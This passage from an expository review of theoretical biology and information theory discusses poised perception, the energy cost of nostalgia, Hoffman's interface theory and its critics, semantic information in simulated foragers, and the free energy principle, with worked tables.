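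Improvements in accuracy down to d_min last even if the world becomes more complex. Below d_min, β has to grow in proportion to log N to maintain the same accuracy. If the world's complexity grows too fast for β to keep up, selection drives organisms back to d_min. Marzen and DeDeo therefore expect well-adapted organisms to be only just able to make the subtlest distinctions in their environment, which they call "poised perception".

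The paper applies this idea to harmless prey that imitate toxic species. Predators should learn to separate toxic from edible prey without distinguishing very similar toxic species. A mimic would then only have to resemble a toxic species about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other. Where many equally toxic species live together, mimics should be less accurate. This prediction is testable, though it assumes that predators' eyesight drives the mimicry.

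The levelling off depends on the number of harmless substitutes growing as fast as the number of states. Randomly drawn penalties guarantee this, but some natural ones don't. For example, if an animal estimates a quantity that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and its penalty is the squared error, it needs ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits to keep the average penalty at D. Each doubling of σ therefore adds one bit. Marzen and DeDeo point this out, and add that they leave out the resources needed to process information once it has arrived.

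### The energy cost of useless memory

Nerve cells use a lot of energy, which is one reason to discard information. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) gives another reason, which applies even to single molecules. The paper's model is a system at constant temperature, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal. In each time step, the signal changes while the system stays as it was, and then the system adjusts.

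The system's state s_t carries information about the present signal x_t, which is its memory. It may also carry information about the next signal, x_{t+1}, which is its predictive power. Still and colleagues call the difference "nostalgia" and prove that it determines how much work goes to waste, on average, when the signal changes:

wasted work = kT ln 2 × [I(s_t; x_t) − I(s_t; x_{t+1})]

Here T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the information is in bits. The reason is that a correlation between a system and its signal stores usable energy. When the signal changes, the part of the correlation that doesn't carry over to the new signal disappears, and nothing can recover its energy.

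For example, a signal might have two equally common values and stay the same from one step to the next 90 per cent of the time. A system that mirrors it perfectly has 1 bit of memory, of which 0.531 bits help predict the next value and 0.469 are nostalgia. The whole bit would be nostalgia if each value were a fresh coin toss, and none of it would be if the signal never changed.

Total nostalgia sets only a minimum on the total energy wasted, because the system can waste more while it adjusts. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found that in simple models nostalgia accounts for all the waste when the signal changes extremely slowly. The minimum set by nostalgia also raises the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information, because a device that retains memories must release additional heat for its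 nostalgia.

Still and colleagues assume that the system doesn't influence the signal. This rules out most animals and a swimming *E. coli*, which changes the concentration it senses by moving. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) identifies a further condition for the minimum on total waste: the system's free energy (its store of usable energy) falls as the system settles.

The wasted energy is also tiny. At 300 kelvin, each bit of nostalgia wastes about 17 thousandths of an electronvolt. One molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 500 thousandths, roughly as much as 29 bits waste. A cell could probably save much more energy on the sensors themselves.

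Still and colleagues conclude that a system with memory that runs at maximal efficiency must be predictive. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) drops the memory condition and infers that *any* sufficiently efficient system must hold a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. That doesn't follow, because a system without memory has no nostalgia even if it predicts nothing. The doorstop, which has only one state, is an example.

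An agent couldn't record everything even if memory used no resources. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat an agent as a computation running inside its world. An example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change colour according to the colours around them. Patterns in the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of cells could in principle be an agent. A patch of n cells has at most 2ⁿ states, and each cell outside it doubles the number of states the whole grid can have. The world therefore always has more capacity than the agent, and there are sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent can't produce.

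This limit applies to the state of the world more than to its laws. The rules of the Game of Life fit in a few sentences, so an agent in the grid could know them exactly and still have no room to record the colour of every cell.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that their agent does best if it never stops learning. But the agent's objective is "interactivity", meaning how much its past behaviour shortens the shortest description of its future behaviour. They estimate this by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The result doesn't carry over to survival, since Eubanks's player, who engages only on even turns, lives forever without learning anything.

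### Fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that a perceiver that has to leave out most of the world usually doesn't have even a coarse but faithful picture of the rest. *The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, compares perception to a computer desktop, which is useful because its icons hide what goes on inside the machine. On this view, even space and time may be part of the interface rather than the world.

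Hoffman's group supports the theory with a game in which organisms choose among territories that contain different amounts of a resource. The payoff peaks in the middle, as it does with water, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. In one version the amount runs from 1 to 11, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The organism sees each territory only as red or green.

A truthful perceiver splits the amounts at a single point, so the colours preserve their order. Its best option is to see amounts from 4 to 11 as green, and its green territories then yield an average fitness of 12.5. An interface perceiver can see 4 to 8 as green and everything else as red, which raises the average to 17.6. It can't tell 1 from 11, but those amounts are equally bad for its fitness.

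The simulations start with organisms that have random colour schemes, and those that collect more payoff leave more offspring. In Hoffman, Singh and Mark's *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, truthful perception can go extinct in such simulations. A critic in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* discussion objects that the limits of perception, such as our blindness to X-rays, don't make it false. That is a fair reply to some of Hoffman's examples, but the red that covers both 1 and 11 loses the order of the amounts as well as detail.

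In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Stephens and colleagues proved a theorem comparing two strategies that have the same senses. "Truth" works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation and looks up the payoff for that state. "Fitness-only" averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused the sensation, weighted by their probabilities.

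Their example has three foods and two sensations, which we can call sweet and sour.

| Food | Share of all food | Chance it tastes sweet | Chance it tastes sour | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sweet food is most likely to be B, which is worth 4, and sour food is most likely to be C, which is worth 3. The Truth strategy therefore chooses sweet food, which yields 5 on average. The Fitness-only strategy chooses sour food, which yields 6.6 on average because one sour item in five is the valuable food A.

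According to the theorem, if the payoffs and the prior probabilities of the world's states are random, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations. This lower bound is one third for four sensations and 98 per cent for 101. The theorem applies to infinite populations and sufficiently large finite ones.

The proof starts from the definition of Fitness-only, which picks the sensation with the highest expected payoff, so Truth can't pick a better one. Truth can do equally well only if both strategies rank the same sensation highest. Prakash and colleagues count n ways for this to happen out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sensations, which gives a probability of 2/(n − 1).

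This counting argument seems doubtful because it treats the two favourites as unrelated, even though both depend on the same payoffs. If each sensation could come from only one state of the world, the strategies would always agree, no matter how many sensations there were.

The larger problem is that the theorem compares two strategies with the same senses. It shows that averaging over the possible states of the world does better than acting on the most likely one, not that inaccurate senses do better than accurate ones. Fitness-only, the winning strategy, also uses correct probabilities for those states, which are what Wentworth's best regulator stores. Prakash and colleagues reply that they described both strategies in terms of an objective world only to compare them on equal terms, and that they reject this view of perception. An organism could follow Fitness-only without calculating any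 probabilities if selection had given it a taste for sour food, but that taste would be right only as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

### One payoff or many

The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied in 2019 that Hoffman's argument works only for agents that respond to single cues. An agent that has to combine information from different sources needs to represent the facts before it can tell what is useful. If red berries are safe only in June and black ones only in September, neither colour has a fixed payoff, so a bird has to perceive the colour itself and combine it with the season.

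In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) make a related objection and test it with Hoffman's own method. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. To choose where to lay its eggs, the frog could treat very fresh and very salty pools alike. But if it also eats fly larvae that live in fresh water, a frog that can't tell these pools apart will often go to the wrong one for food.

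Their simulations use the 11 amounts and two colours, with 1,000 organisms and 1,500 generations. Each organism makes 100 choices in its lifetime. The payoff function can differ from one choice to the next, but it always peaks somewhere in the middle. The organism knows which function applies and can prefer red for one task and green for another, but its colour scheme is fixed for life. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of payoff functions and counted how often the most common colour scheme was truthful, meaning that it preserved order.

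| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a truthful scheme won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

They drew the payoff functions at random, so many were similar. When they instead chose pairs of functions by overlap, two functions were enough to favour a truthful scheme. It won in 91 per cent of simulations when the functions overlapped by half, and in all of them when the overlap was about a tenth, even though about 99 per cent of the possible colour schemes are not truthful.

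The result depends on perception staying the same when the goal changes. If the frog's pools looked different when it was hungry, it could have a separate interface for each task. As evidence for this stability, Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them, but they acknowledge that the question is controversial. They also assume that similar amounts have similar payoffs. Perception can count as "truthful" here with almost no detail. The usual winner saw about half the amounts as red and the rest as green, so it could tell only low from high. This is still a model in the strict structural sense, because it preserves the order of the amounts.

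Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version. The penalty for giving two states the same percept depends on how much their payoffs differ, averaged over all tasks. A fixed code makes no errors in estimating payoffs if and only if it merges just those states that have the same payoff on every task, apart from tasks that have zero probability. The frog shows how this works with five levels of salinity:

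| Salinity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for laying eggs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff for finding larvae | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To lay eggs, the frog needs only three percepts, because levels 1 and 5 are equivalent, as are 2 and 4. It also needs only three to find larvae, because levels 3, 4 and 5 are equivalent. To do both without error, it has to distinguish all five levels. If it can have only fewer percepts, its best code merges the levels that it does the least harm to confuse, giving more weight to frequent or important tasks. Hoffman's result is the special case of one task, and the simulations by Berke and colleagues are an example with many.

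How accurate a model needs to be depends on how many payoffs it has to serve. With a single fixed payoff, selection favors a code that is useful for that payoff, because an accurate code would waste capacity on differences that don't matter. Selection favors an accurate code when one perceptual system has to serve many different payoffs, because the facts are all the tasks have in common. Even then, the code needs to be accurate only about differences that matter to at least one task. Wentworth's theorem about memory has the same structure.

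Having many goals also tends to make the code larger. In Marzen and DeDeo's random worlds, two states can share a percept only if confusing them carries a small penalty for every goal. If 1 per cent of confusions carry a small penalty for any one goal, and the penalties for different goals are unrelated, only one confusion in 10,000 carries a small penalty for both of two goals. The upper limit on the code's size then doubles to about 13 bits. Each further goal raises the limit by the same amount until the organism distinguishes every state.

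Dalla Riva cites a 2015 objection by the psychologist Barton Anderson that an animal that perceives only how good or bad its condition is can't tell in which direction to correct it. For example, blood sugar can be dangerously high or dangerously low. If both felt the same, the body would have no basis for releasing glucose rather than storing it. The objection counts against the view that survival favours an interface because it is a single goal with a single payoff.

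Hoffman's foragers don't need to know whether a territory has too little or too much of a resource, because they only choose among territories and never change the amount of anything. A regulator has to change amounts, and each of its actions has its own payoff. Releasing glucose helps when blood sugar is low and harms when it is high, while storing it does the reverse. So even an animal whose only goal is to stay alive needs some accuracy, at least about which side of the safe range its blood sugar is on.

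## A forager whose information about food is scrambled

Much of the information an animal shares with its surroundings doesn't affect whether it survives. To find out which part does, one could destroy some of the information and count how many more animals die. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) based a general definition on this idea in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its environment *syntactic information*, and they call the part that causally affects whether the system continues to exist *semantic information*.

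Suppose food is equally likely to be on a forager's left or right, and the forager has time to search only one side. It survives 90 per cent of the time if it finds the food and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A forager that remembers the correct side and goes there has 1 bit of information about the food, and it survives 90 per cent of the time.

If we randomly shuffle memories among many such foragers, each in its own patch, half the foragers still remember "left" and half the patches still have food on the left. But a forager's memory is no longer related to where its food is. The joint distribution p(x,y) of forager and environment has become the product p(x)p(y), which has zero mutual information. Half the foragers now go to the wrong side, and survival falls to 60 per cent.

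The *viability value* of the information is the forager's viability without scrambling minus its viability with scrambling. If viability is the chance of survival, the value here is 30 percentage points.

| What the forager does | Bits about the food | Survival | Survival if scrambled | Viability value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes to the side it remembers | 1 | 90% | 60% | +30 points |
| the same, but its memory is wrong one time in ten | 0.53 | 84% | 60% | +24 points |
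| remembers correctly but picks a side at random | 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| remembers correctly and goes to the other side | 1 | 30% | 60% | −30 points |

The last forager would live longer if it had no information about food, so the value of its information is negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert welcome negative values because they want a definition under which information can misrepresent the world.

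### Which bits matter

Scrambling all the information shows how valuable it is as a whole, but not which parts are valuable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit of information about which of two places has food and 1,000 bits about things that never affect it, so only one of its 1,001 bits matters.

They isolate that bit by partially scrambling the information. They merge some states of the environment, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes them, and check whether viability changes. Among the mergers that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. That amount is the system's semantic information.

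In the simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and a forager in the middle place knows which one. That knowledge is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The forager can eat anything in its own place or next to it, so it reaches food in the three middle places immediately. It can therefore treat those three places as one without losing anything. The merged variable has probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and contains 1.37 bits.

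The optimal merger also gives each of the forager's states a meaning, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call its *semantic content*. The memory "place 1" means "the food is in place 1", but the memory "place 2" means only "the food is in one of the three middle places". Virgo and colleagues also let an observer attach beliefs to states, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert test whether the beliefs make any difference.

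Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability by negative entropy, so a system's viability falls as its possible states become more widely spread. They don't use the chance of survival because nobody can list the states in which a real organism is alive. High entropy limits the chance of survival because living states are rare. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify one of a system's possible states but 100 to specify one of its living states. If the system's entropy is 550 bits, its chance of being alive is at most about (1,000 − 550)/(1,000 − 100), or one half.

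The limit works in only one direction. Low entropy doesn't show that a system is alive, as the cold-storage problem with Conant and Ashby's theorem suggested. In the five-place simulation, Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this problem by giving the dead state 100 bits of internal entropy, since there are many more ways to be dead than alive. The viability value is then 22.1 bits, mostly from foragers that starve when their memories are scrambled. The value is −13.7 bits for a forager that moves away from the remembered food. Both foragers have 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the amount doesn't depend on whether the information helps or harms them.

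A useful bit can bring a system far more energy than it takes to acquire. At room temperature, acquiring a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. If a hungry system uses that bit to choose which of two places has a hamburger containing a million joules, it gains half a million joules more on average than it would by guessing.

### Agents as systems with much semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has semantic information. They illustrate the idea with examples of things moved between environments. If rocks are moved to different fields, about as many will have crumbled after a year as if they had been left in place. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be much the same an hour later. But birds that remember where they have hidden food will be more likely to die if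 moved to an unfamiliar forest.

This distinguishes agents from boulders without making a special exception for boulders. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggest that high semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, go further, calling the use of such information one of the most distinctive features of living systems.

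Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave it to future work to decide whether to measure agency by the number of semantic bits or by viability value. The forager that avoids food is as much an agent as the one that seeks it under the first measure, but less of an agent than a rock under the second.

### How bad a sensor can get

The foragers so far start with information and never acquire more. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this initial information *stored* semantic information, and distinguish it from *observed* semantic information, which a system acquires over time. For observed information they use transfer entropy, which is the number of bits that the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when the system's present state is known.

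Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simulated foragers of this kind. Each moves at constant speed across a large square with about a thousand scattered pieces of food, which decay and reappear elsewhere. The forager burns fuel steadily and dies when its tank is empty. One piece of food refills a tenth of the tank. The forager detects food up to 4 units away, turns towards the nearest piece and keeps going until it collects some food. It can collect any food within 1 unit.

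Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the information by making the sensor report a direction drawn at random, with equal probability, from a range on either side of the true one. If the range covers a fraction η of the full circle, the sensor provides log₂(1/η) bits per detection, so a range of half the circle gives 1 bit and a quarter gives 2. They measured viability as expected lifetime and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

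Lifetimes barely changed until the possible error in the food's direction reached about 14.5 degrees either way, and then they fell steeply. The forager gets food by passing within 1 unit of it, so when the food is 4 units away, the largest error that still brings it within reach is the angle whose sine is 1/4. This corresponds to 3.6 bits of information about the food's direction. Reducing the noise further only spares the forager small detours, which shorten its life by at most about 4 per cent according to the paper's formula.

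On the safe side of the threshold, runs lasted about 750 time steps on average, 15 times as long as a full tank of fuel lasts. A forager with a useless sensor starts with half a tank. At the speed used in the main simulation, it survives for about 80% of the time a full tank would last, because it runs into some food by luck. If food is dense enough, even this forager survives almost indefinitely.

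The threshold stayed the same for foragers that moved at different speeds or wandered randomly between meals, but it does depend on the forager's body. With a reach of 2 units instead of 1, the forager would need only 2.6 bits per detection. It would have less semantic information, and by that measure be less of an agent, but it would be no worse at staying alive.

The 3.6 bits also apply only to a forager that sets its course once and doesn't correct it. One that kept checking its direction could presumably manage with a much worse sensor, as *E. coli* does with a hundredth of a bit per second.

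Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, object that the foragers always know where the nearest food is. They simulate a bacterium that has to find food by running and tumbling. It lives on a grid of 100 squares with a food source that moves. At each step it counts the food on its own square and the neighbouring ones, up to nine pieces. If the count is zero or has dropped, it moves in a random direction. Otherwise it continues straight on. It starves after 20 steps without eating.

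Brand and colleagues limited how high the bacterium could count. Survival was only slightly worse with limits of four to eight than with a limit of nine, but it dropped markedly below four. When food was scarcest, a limit of three kept survival within 10 per cent of the maximum, since there was rarely more food to count. In that environment, however, survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy. Where food was more plentiful, extra information eventually stopped improving survival.

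Later work supports using transfer entropy rather than plain mutual information. Maurizio Magarini, one of Brand's co-authors, reports in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) that a simulated bacterium can survive as well as possible without maximal mutual information, and that its viability follows transfer entropy more closely. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) measures transfer entropy in both directions, because a navigating animal's movements also change what it senses next. Bartlett and colleagues review similar thresholds in networks of oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model planet whose living things regulate its climate. These results come from simulations. Bartlett and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with synthetic cells and with self-copying molecules under changing light.

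### Equal information, opposite results

Scrambling a forager's information shows that this particular forager benefits from it. Showing that every successful forager needs some information requires a proof, such as the theorem by LuValle and colleagues about the regulator that has to match a coin toss.

The theorem's minimum of 1 − h(ε) bits for every link comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result. Someone who sees only the outcome and guesses that the coin landed the same way is wrong with probability ε, the regulator's failure rate. At most h(ε) of the coin's 1 bit of uncertainty therefore remains. If the coin determines where the food is, a forager that reaches the correct side nine times in ten needs at least 0.53 bits at every link. The forager in the table whose memory is wrong one time in ten has exactly this minimum.

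An agent therefore needs information when the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and leave it no other way to reach the outcome. Even then, it needs the information to do better than chance, not necessarily to survive. The blind foragers in the table, for example, survive 60 per cent of the time.

Information isn't sufficient either. LuValle and colleagues' inverting controller carries as much information as their corrective one, but succeeds in 21.2 per cent of trials instead of 78.8. The gap widens with better components. Without any noise, every link carries a full bit, and the corrective controller always succeeds while the inverting one always fails. A third controller, which ignores the sensor and acts at random, succeeds half the time.

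Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability value does distinguish the controllers. Replacing the internal channel's signal with random ones would lower the corrective controller's survival by 28.8 percentage points and raise the inverting controller's by the same amount. LuValle and colleagues propose a similar comparison for organisms, measuring survival with a channel intact and with it disrupted. The experimenter would have to make sure the disruption didn't harm the organism in some other way.

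LuValle and colleagues also looked for exchanges of information in a system where nothing is being regulated. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They joined 210 cells in a ring and called ten of them the agent and the other 200 the environment, with a separate rule for each part. They ran each of 2,000 pairs of rules from 16 random starting patterns. After 64 steps they flipped one cell, and over the next 32 steps they tracked which cells differed from an unflipped copy.

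This gave three scores: how much a change inside the agent spreads to the environment, how much a change in the environment spreads to the agent, and how much a change inside the agent persists there. *Coupling* is the third score times the sum of the first two. It was above zero in 1,625 of the 2,000 pairs and averaged 0.023. The environment had more influence on the agent in 900 pairs, and the agent had more influence on the environment in 725. A ring in which every cell followed rule 90 scored 0.123, more than five times the average, though it has no task at which it could succeed or fail. Causal exchange of information is therefore common among systems that nobody would call regulators.

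Compressibility was a poor guide to coupling. In one pair, the agent's pattern became much more regular over 512 steps, and its compressed size fell from 0.62 to 0.14 bits per cell, but coupling hardly changed, going from 0.076 to 0.073. LuValle and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't apply to these scores, because it concerns a regulator with a defined task.

### What the experimenter chooses

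Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on where one draws the boundary between system and environment, on the time span and on the initial probabilities. The choice of time span alone can reduce the measured value of information to zero. A forager with reserves for five days can't starve within two, so information about food has no effect on its survival over that period. The information also has no effect over a span so long that every forager is dead by the end. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a span between a tenth of a second and a hundred years. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025), which applies the theory to medicine, also notes that the result depends strictly on the moment chosen.

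The method of scrambling matters just as much. In the five-place simulation, merging places leaves 1.37 bits. But an experimenter who could give the forager false memories could make it remember "far left" or "far right" at random whenever the food is in one of the middle places, and it would still eat immediately. Its memory would have to be right only when the food is at one end, which is two cases out of five and takes 0.4 bits. No additional foragers would starve, so most of the 1.37 bits weren't necessary for survival.

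Researchers must also choose how to define viability. Bartlett and colleagues describe it as an emergent property of the system's own dynamics, not a goal imposed from outside. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist determines the viability function, though they hope someone could eventually derive it objectively. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops viability and measures how much scrambling changes the system's future course. This measure doesn't require a definition of survival, but it also doesn't show whether the information helps the system survive.

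LuValle and colleagues found that widening the agent from six cells to twenty in one pair of automata reversed the main direction of influence, from inward to outward. The extra cells also switched to the agent's rule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of moving the boundary. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) tries to find individuals in cellular automata without marking out a region beforehand. He defines a lineage as a series of regions whose contents largely determine one another, and in which changes to earlier regions affect later ones. The method still needs a threshold for how much may change from step to step, and varying that threshold shows which individuals are robust.

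Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, time span and initial probabilities that make semantic information, or its value, as large as possible. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but it would also favour the conditions under which a system depends most on information. A hardy animal that rarely needs information could then look like less of an agent than a delicate one.

### A useful correlation that predicts nothing

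None of this requires a predictive model. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their theory sidesteps the question of what internal models a system uses, if any. The forager in their simulation never updates its memory of where the food is, so if the food moved, the forager would still go to the old place.

*Agentic Information Theory* (2025) takes the opposite starting point, an agent that builds the smallest model that predicts its environment as well as possible. But this agent observes without acting, so its model can't help it find food.

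Suppose the food changes sides every night, and the forager needs a night to reach either side. A forager that goes to the side where it remembers the food will now arrive at the wrong one, while a forager that goes to the other side will find a meal. Both foragers' memories contain the same single bit about where the food was in the evening. Whatever the successful forager "knows" about the food's movements is in the rule that turns its memory into a direction, so measuring the correlation between memory and food would not reveal it.

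## The free energy principle and its claim about everything that persists

Kolchinsky and Wolpert set aside the question of whether a system needs a predictive model to stay alive. According to the free energy principle, an observer can describe anything that persists as if it had such a model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed the principle in 2006 as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to everything that stays distinct from its surroundings, living or not.

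*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls the principle almost tautological. Friston and colleagues start from things that exist and ask how they must then behave, whereas biologists usually ask what a thing must do to exist. The paper compares the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist calculate where a given ball will go but doesn't tell anyone how to throw it. Experiments can't refute the mathematics, but they can refute a model of a particular animal built with it.

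### From persistence to belief

The argument has five steps.

1. A thing that persists keeps returning to the same range of states. For as long as it exists, the thing and its surroundings have a stable probability distribution over their states, called a steady state.
2. A boundary separates the inside from the outside. To an observer who knows the state of the boundary, the inside reveals nothing more about the outside. Statisticians call such a boundary a *Markov blanket*. It consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence. In a cell, these might be the surface of the membrane and the protein filaments beneath it.
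3. Each state of the boundary goes with an average internal state and with certain odds for the external states. As long as different boundary states go with different internal averages, an observer can match each internal average to an external one. This is the *synchronisation map*.
4. The observer can therefore read the average internal state as a belief about the outside.
5. Random fluctuations constantly spread the system's states out. The distribution can stay stable only if something pushes the system back towards its more probable states, which are the less surprising ones. With beliefs defined as in step 4, this push also lowers a quantity that statisticians minimise when they do approximate Bayesian inference.

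That quantity is the *variational free energy*, which is different from the free energy of thermodynamics. The *surprise* of a boundary state b is −log p(b), so rare states are more surprising. If q is a belief about the external state y, the free energy is

F = E_q[−log p(b|y)] + D[q(y) ‖ p(y)]

The first term measures inaccuracy, or how badly the belief accounts for the state of the boundary, averaged over the external states that the belief allows. The second term, the *complexity* of the belief, is the relative entropy between the belief and p(y), the long-run probabilities of the external states. Complexity is low when the belief is close to those probabilities.

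The free energy also equals −log p(b) + D[q(y) ‖ p(y|b)], which is the surprise plus the distance between the belief and the correct probabilities given the boundary. That distance is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise.

### A stone in a field

Suppose a stone lies in a field, and we measure three temperatures, each in degrees above its own long-run average: the air (the outside), the stone's surface (the boundary) and its core (the inside). The surface temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. For every degree that the surface is warmer than usual, the air is on average 1.5 degrees warmer than usual and the core 0.5 degrees warmer. Heat passes between the air and the core only through the surface, and we can assume that if we already know the surface temperature, knowing the core temperature tells us nothing more about the air.

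When the surface is at +2 degrees, the air averages +3 and the core +1, so the synchronisation map multiplies the average core temperature by three. An observer can read an average core temperature of +1 as the belief that the air is at about +3, give or take 1.7 degrees. Without any measurement, the best estimate of the air temperature is 0, give or take 3.5 degrees.

The table compares three possible beliefs about the air when the surface reads +2 to the nearest degree. The surprise of that reading is 3.05 bits.

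| Belief about the air | Inaccuracy (bits) | Complexity (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, give or take 3.5 | 6.38 | 0 | 6.38 |
| +3, give or take 1.7 | 2.05 | 1.00 | 3.05 |
| +4, give or take 0.5 | 1.37 | 3.05 | 4.42 |

The first belief doesn't depend on the surface reading. The last belief fits the reading best, because air at +4 makes a surface reading of +2 most likely, but it doesn't account for how rare such warm air is and is too precise. The middle belief is correct, and its free energy equals the surprise.

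The complexity term makes this an argument for compression. The complexity of the correct belief, averaged over all surface temperatures, is 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between surface and air. Free energy therefore has the same form as the loss that Marzen and DeDeo assign to a perceiver, which is the harm from mistakes plus a penalty for each bit. A belief should include a detail about the world only if the detail increases accuracy by more than it increases complexity. Friston and colleagues add that lower complexity saves energy, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit.

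In the exact version of the theory, the stone gets the middle row by definition, because the average internal state is defined as encoding the correct odds. Nothing that persists can therefore hold an overcomplicated or false belief. This has an odd consequence for the cress with the fast clock. Its internal state at 21 hours regularly occurs three hours before dawn, so that state counts as a belief that dawn is three hours away. The plant runs out of starch even though its belief about the time is accurate. Beliefs can be wrong only if the observer first chooses another way of reading them from the internal states.

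### Two kinds of boundary

The word "boundary" has two meanings in this argument. In the causal sense, inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary. In the statistical sense, inside and outside are independent once the boundary's present state is known. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) traces the claim that the first implies the second to Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), and proves that neither implies the other.

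The problem is that the boundary's present state doesn't record its past. Two neighbours who never speak but read the same newspaper will share some opinions, and today's issue won't explain all of them because some came from last week's.

One counterexample has four variables: external, sensory, active and internal. Each returns to its average at a rate of 1, and each influence that the causal boundary allows has a strength of −2/3. The external and internal variables don't influence each other directly, but they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when both boundary variables are known exactly. In the reverse counterexample, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but the effects cancel and the statistical boundary is perfect.

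Biehl and colleagues also question step 4. In Friston's 2013 version, the belief depended on the actual internal state. They found systems with both kinds of boundary in which no such belief satisfies the theory's equations, and others in which one satisfies them but can be arbitrarily far from the correct odds. Later versions instead use the average or most likely internal state for each boundary state. But that average depends only on the boundary, so it's unclear why the belief should be attributed to the inside.

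The stone has the same problem. Suppose its core varies around the average for each surface temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the core is at +1, the estimate for the air is then +1.5, not +3. The core's actual temperature carries only 0.34 bits of information about the air, while the surface temperature carries 1 bit. The *average* core temperature carries the full bit only because the observer worked it out from the surface.

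Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that the principle covers only systems that have both kinds of boundary, and admitted that early versions hadn't made this explicit. They also accepted that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, and compared this to averaging a brain's electrical responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. They argued that the belief needn't be close to the correct odds, because lowering free energy also lowers surprise if the gap between the two is the same in every state. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant gap.

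Averaging is a reasonable way to study a brain, but it is less satisfying as an account of survival, because an animal has to survive every encounter with a predator.

### How many systems qualify

If the principle needs both boundaries, it matters how often they occur together. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, in which all influences are linear and weak.

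They found that the causal boundary rarely produces an exact statistical one, though the discrepancy can be small. If every influence is a tenth as strong as each variable's tendency to return to its average, their formula leaves a correlation of roughly 0.005 between inside and outside. A defender could call that a boundary for practical purposes, but the approximation gets worse as the influences get stronger.

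The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined also rules out circulation between the inside, the outside and the parts of the boundary, a requirement that is harder to meet. A steady state can include such circulation, which carries the system round among equally probable states, like water in a whirlpool. In the systems they studied, ruling it out forces the parts to influence each other symmetrically, so the boundary affects the inside exactly as strongly as the inside affects the boundary. Living things usually lack this symmetry. They take in food and excrete waste, and their senses and muscles work in opposite directions.

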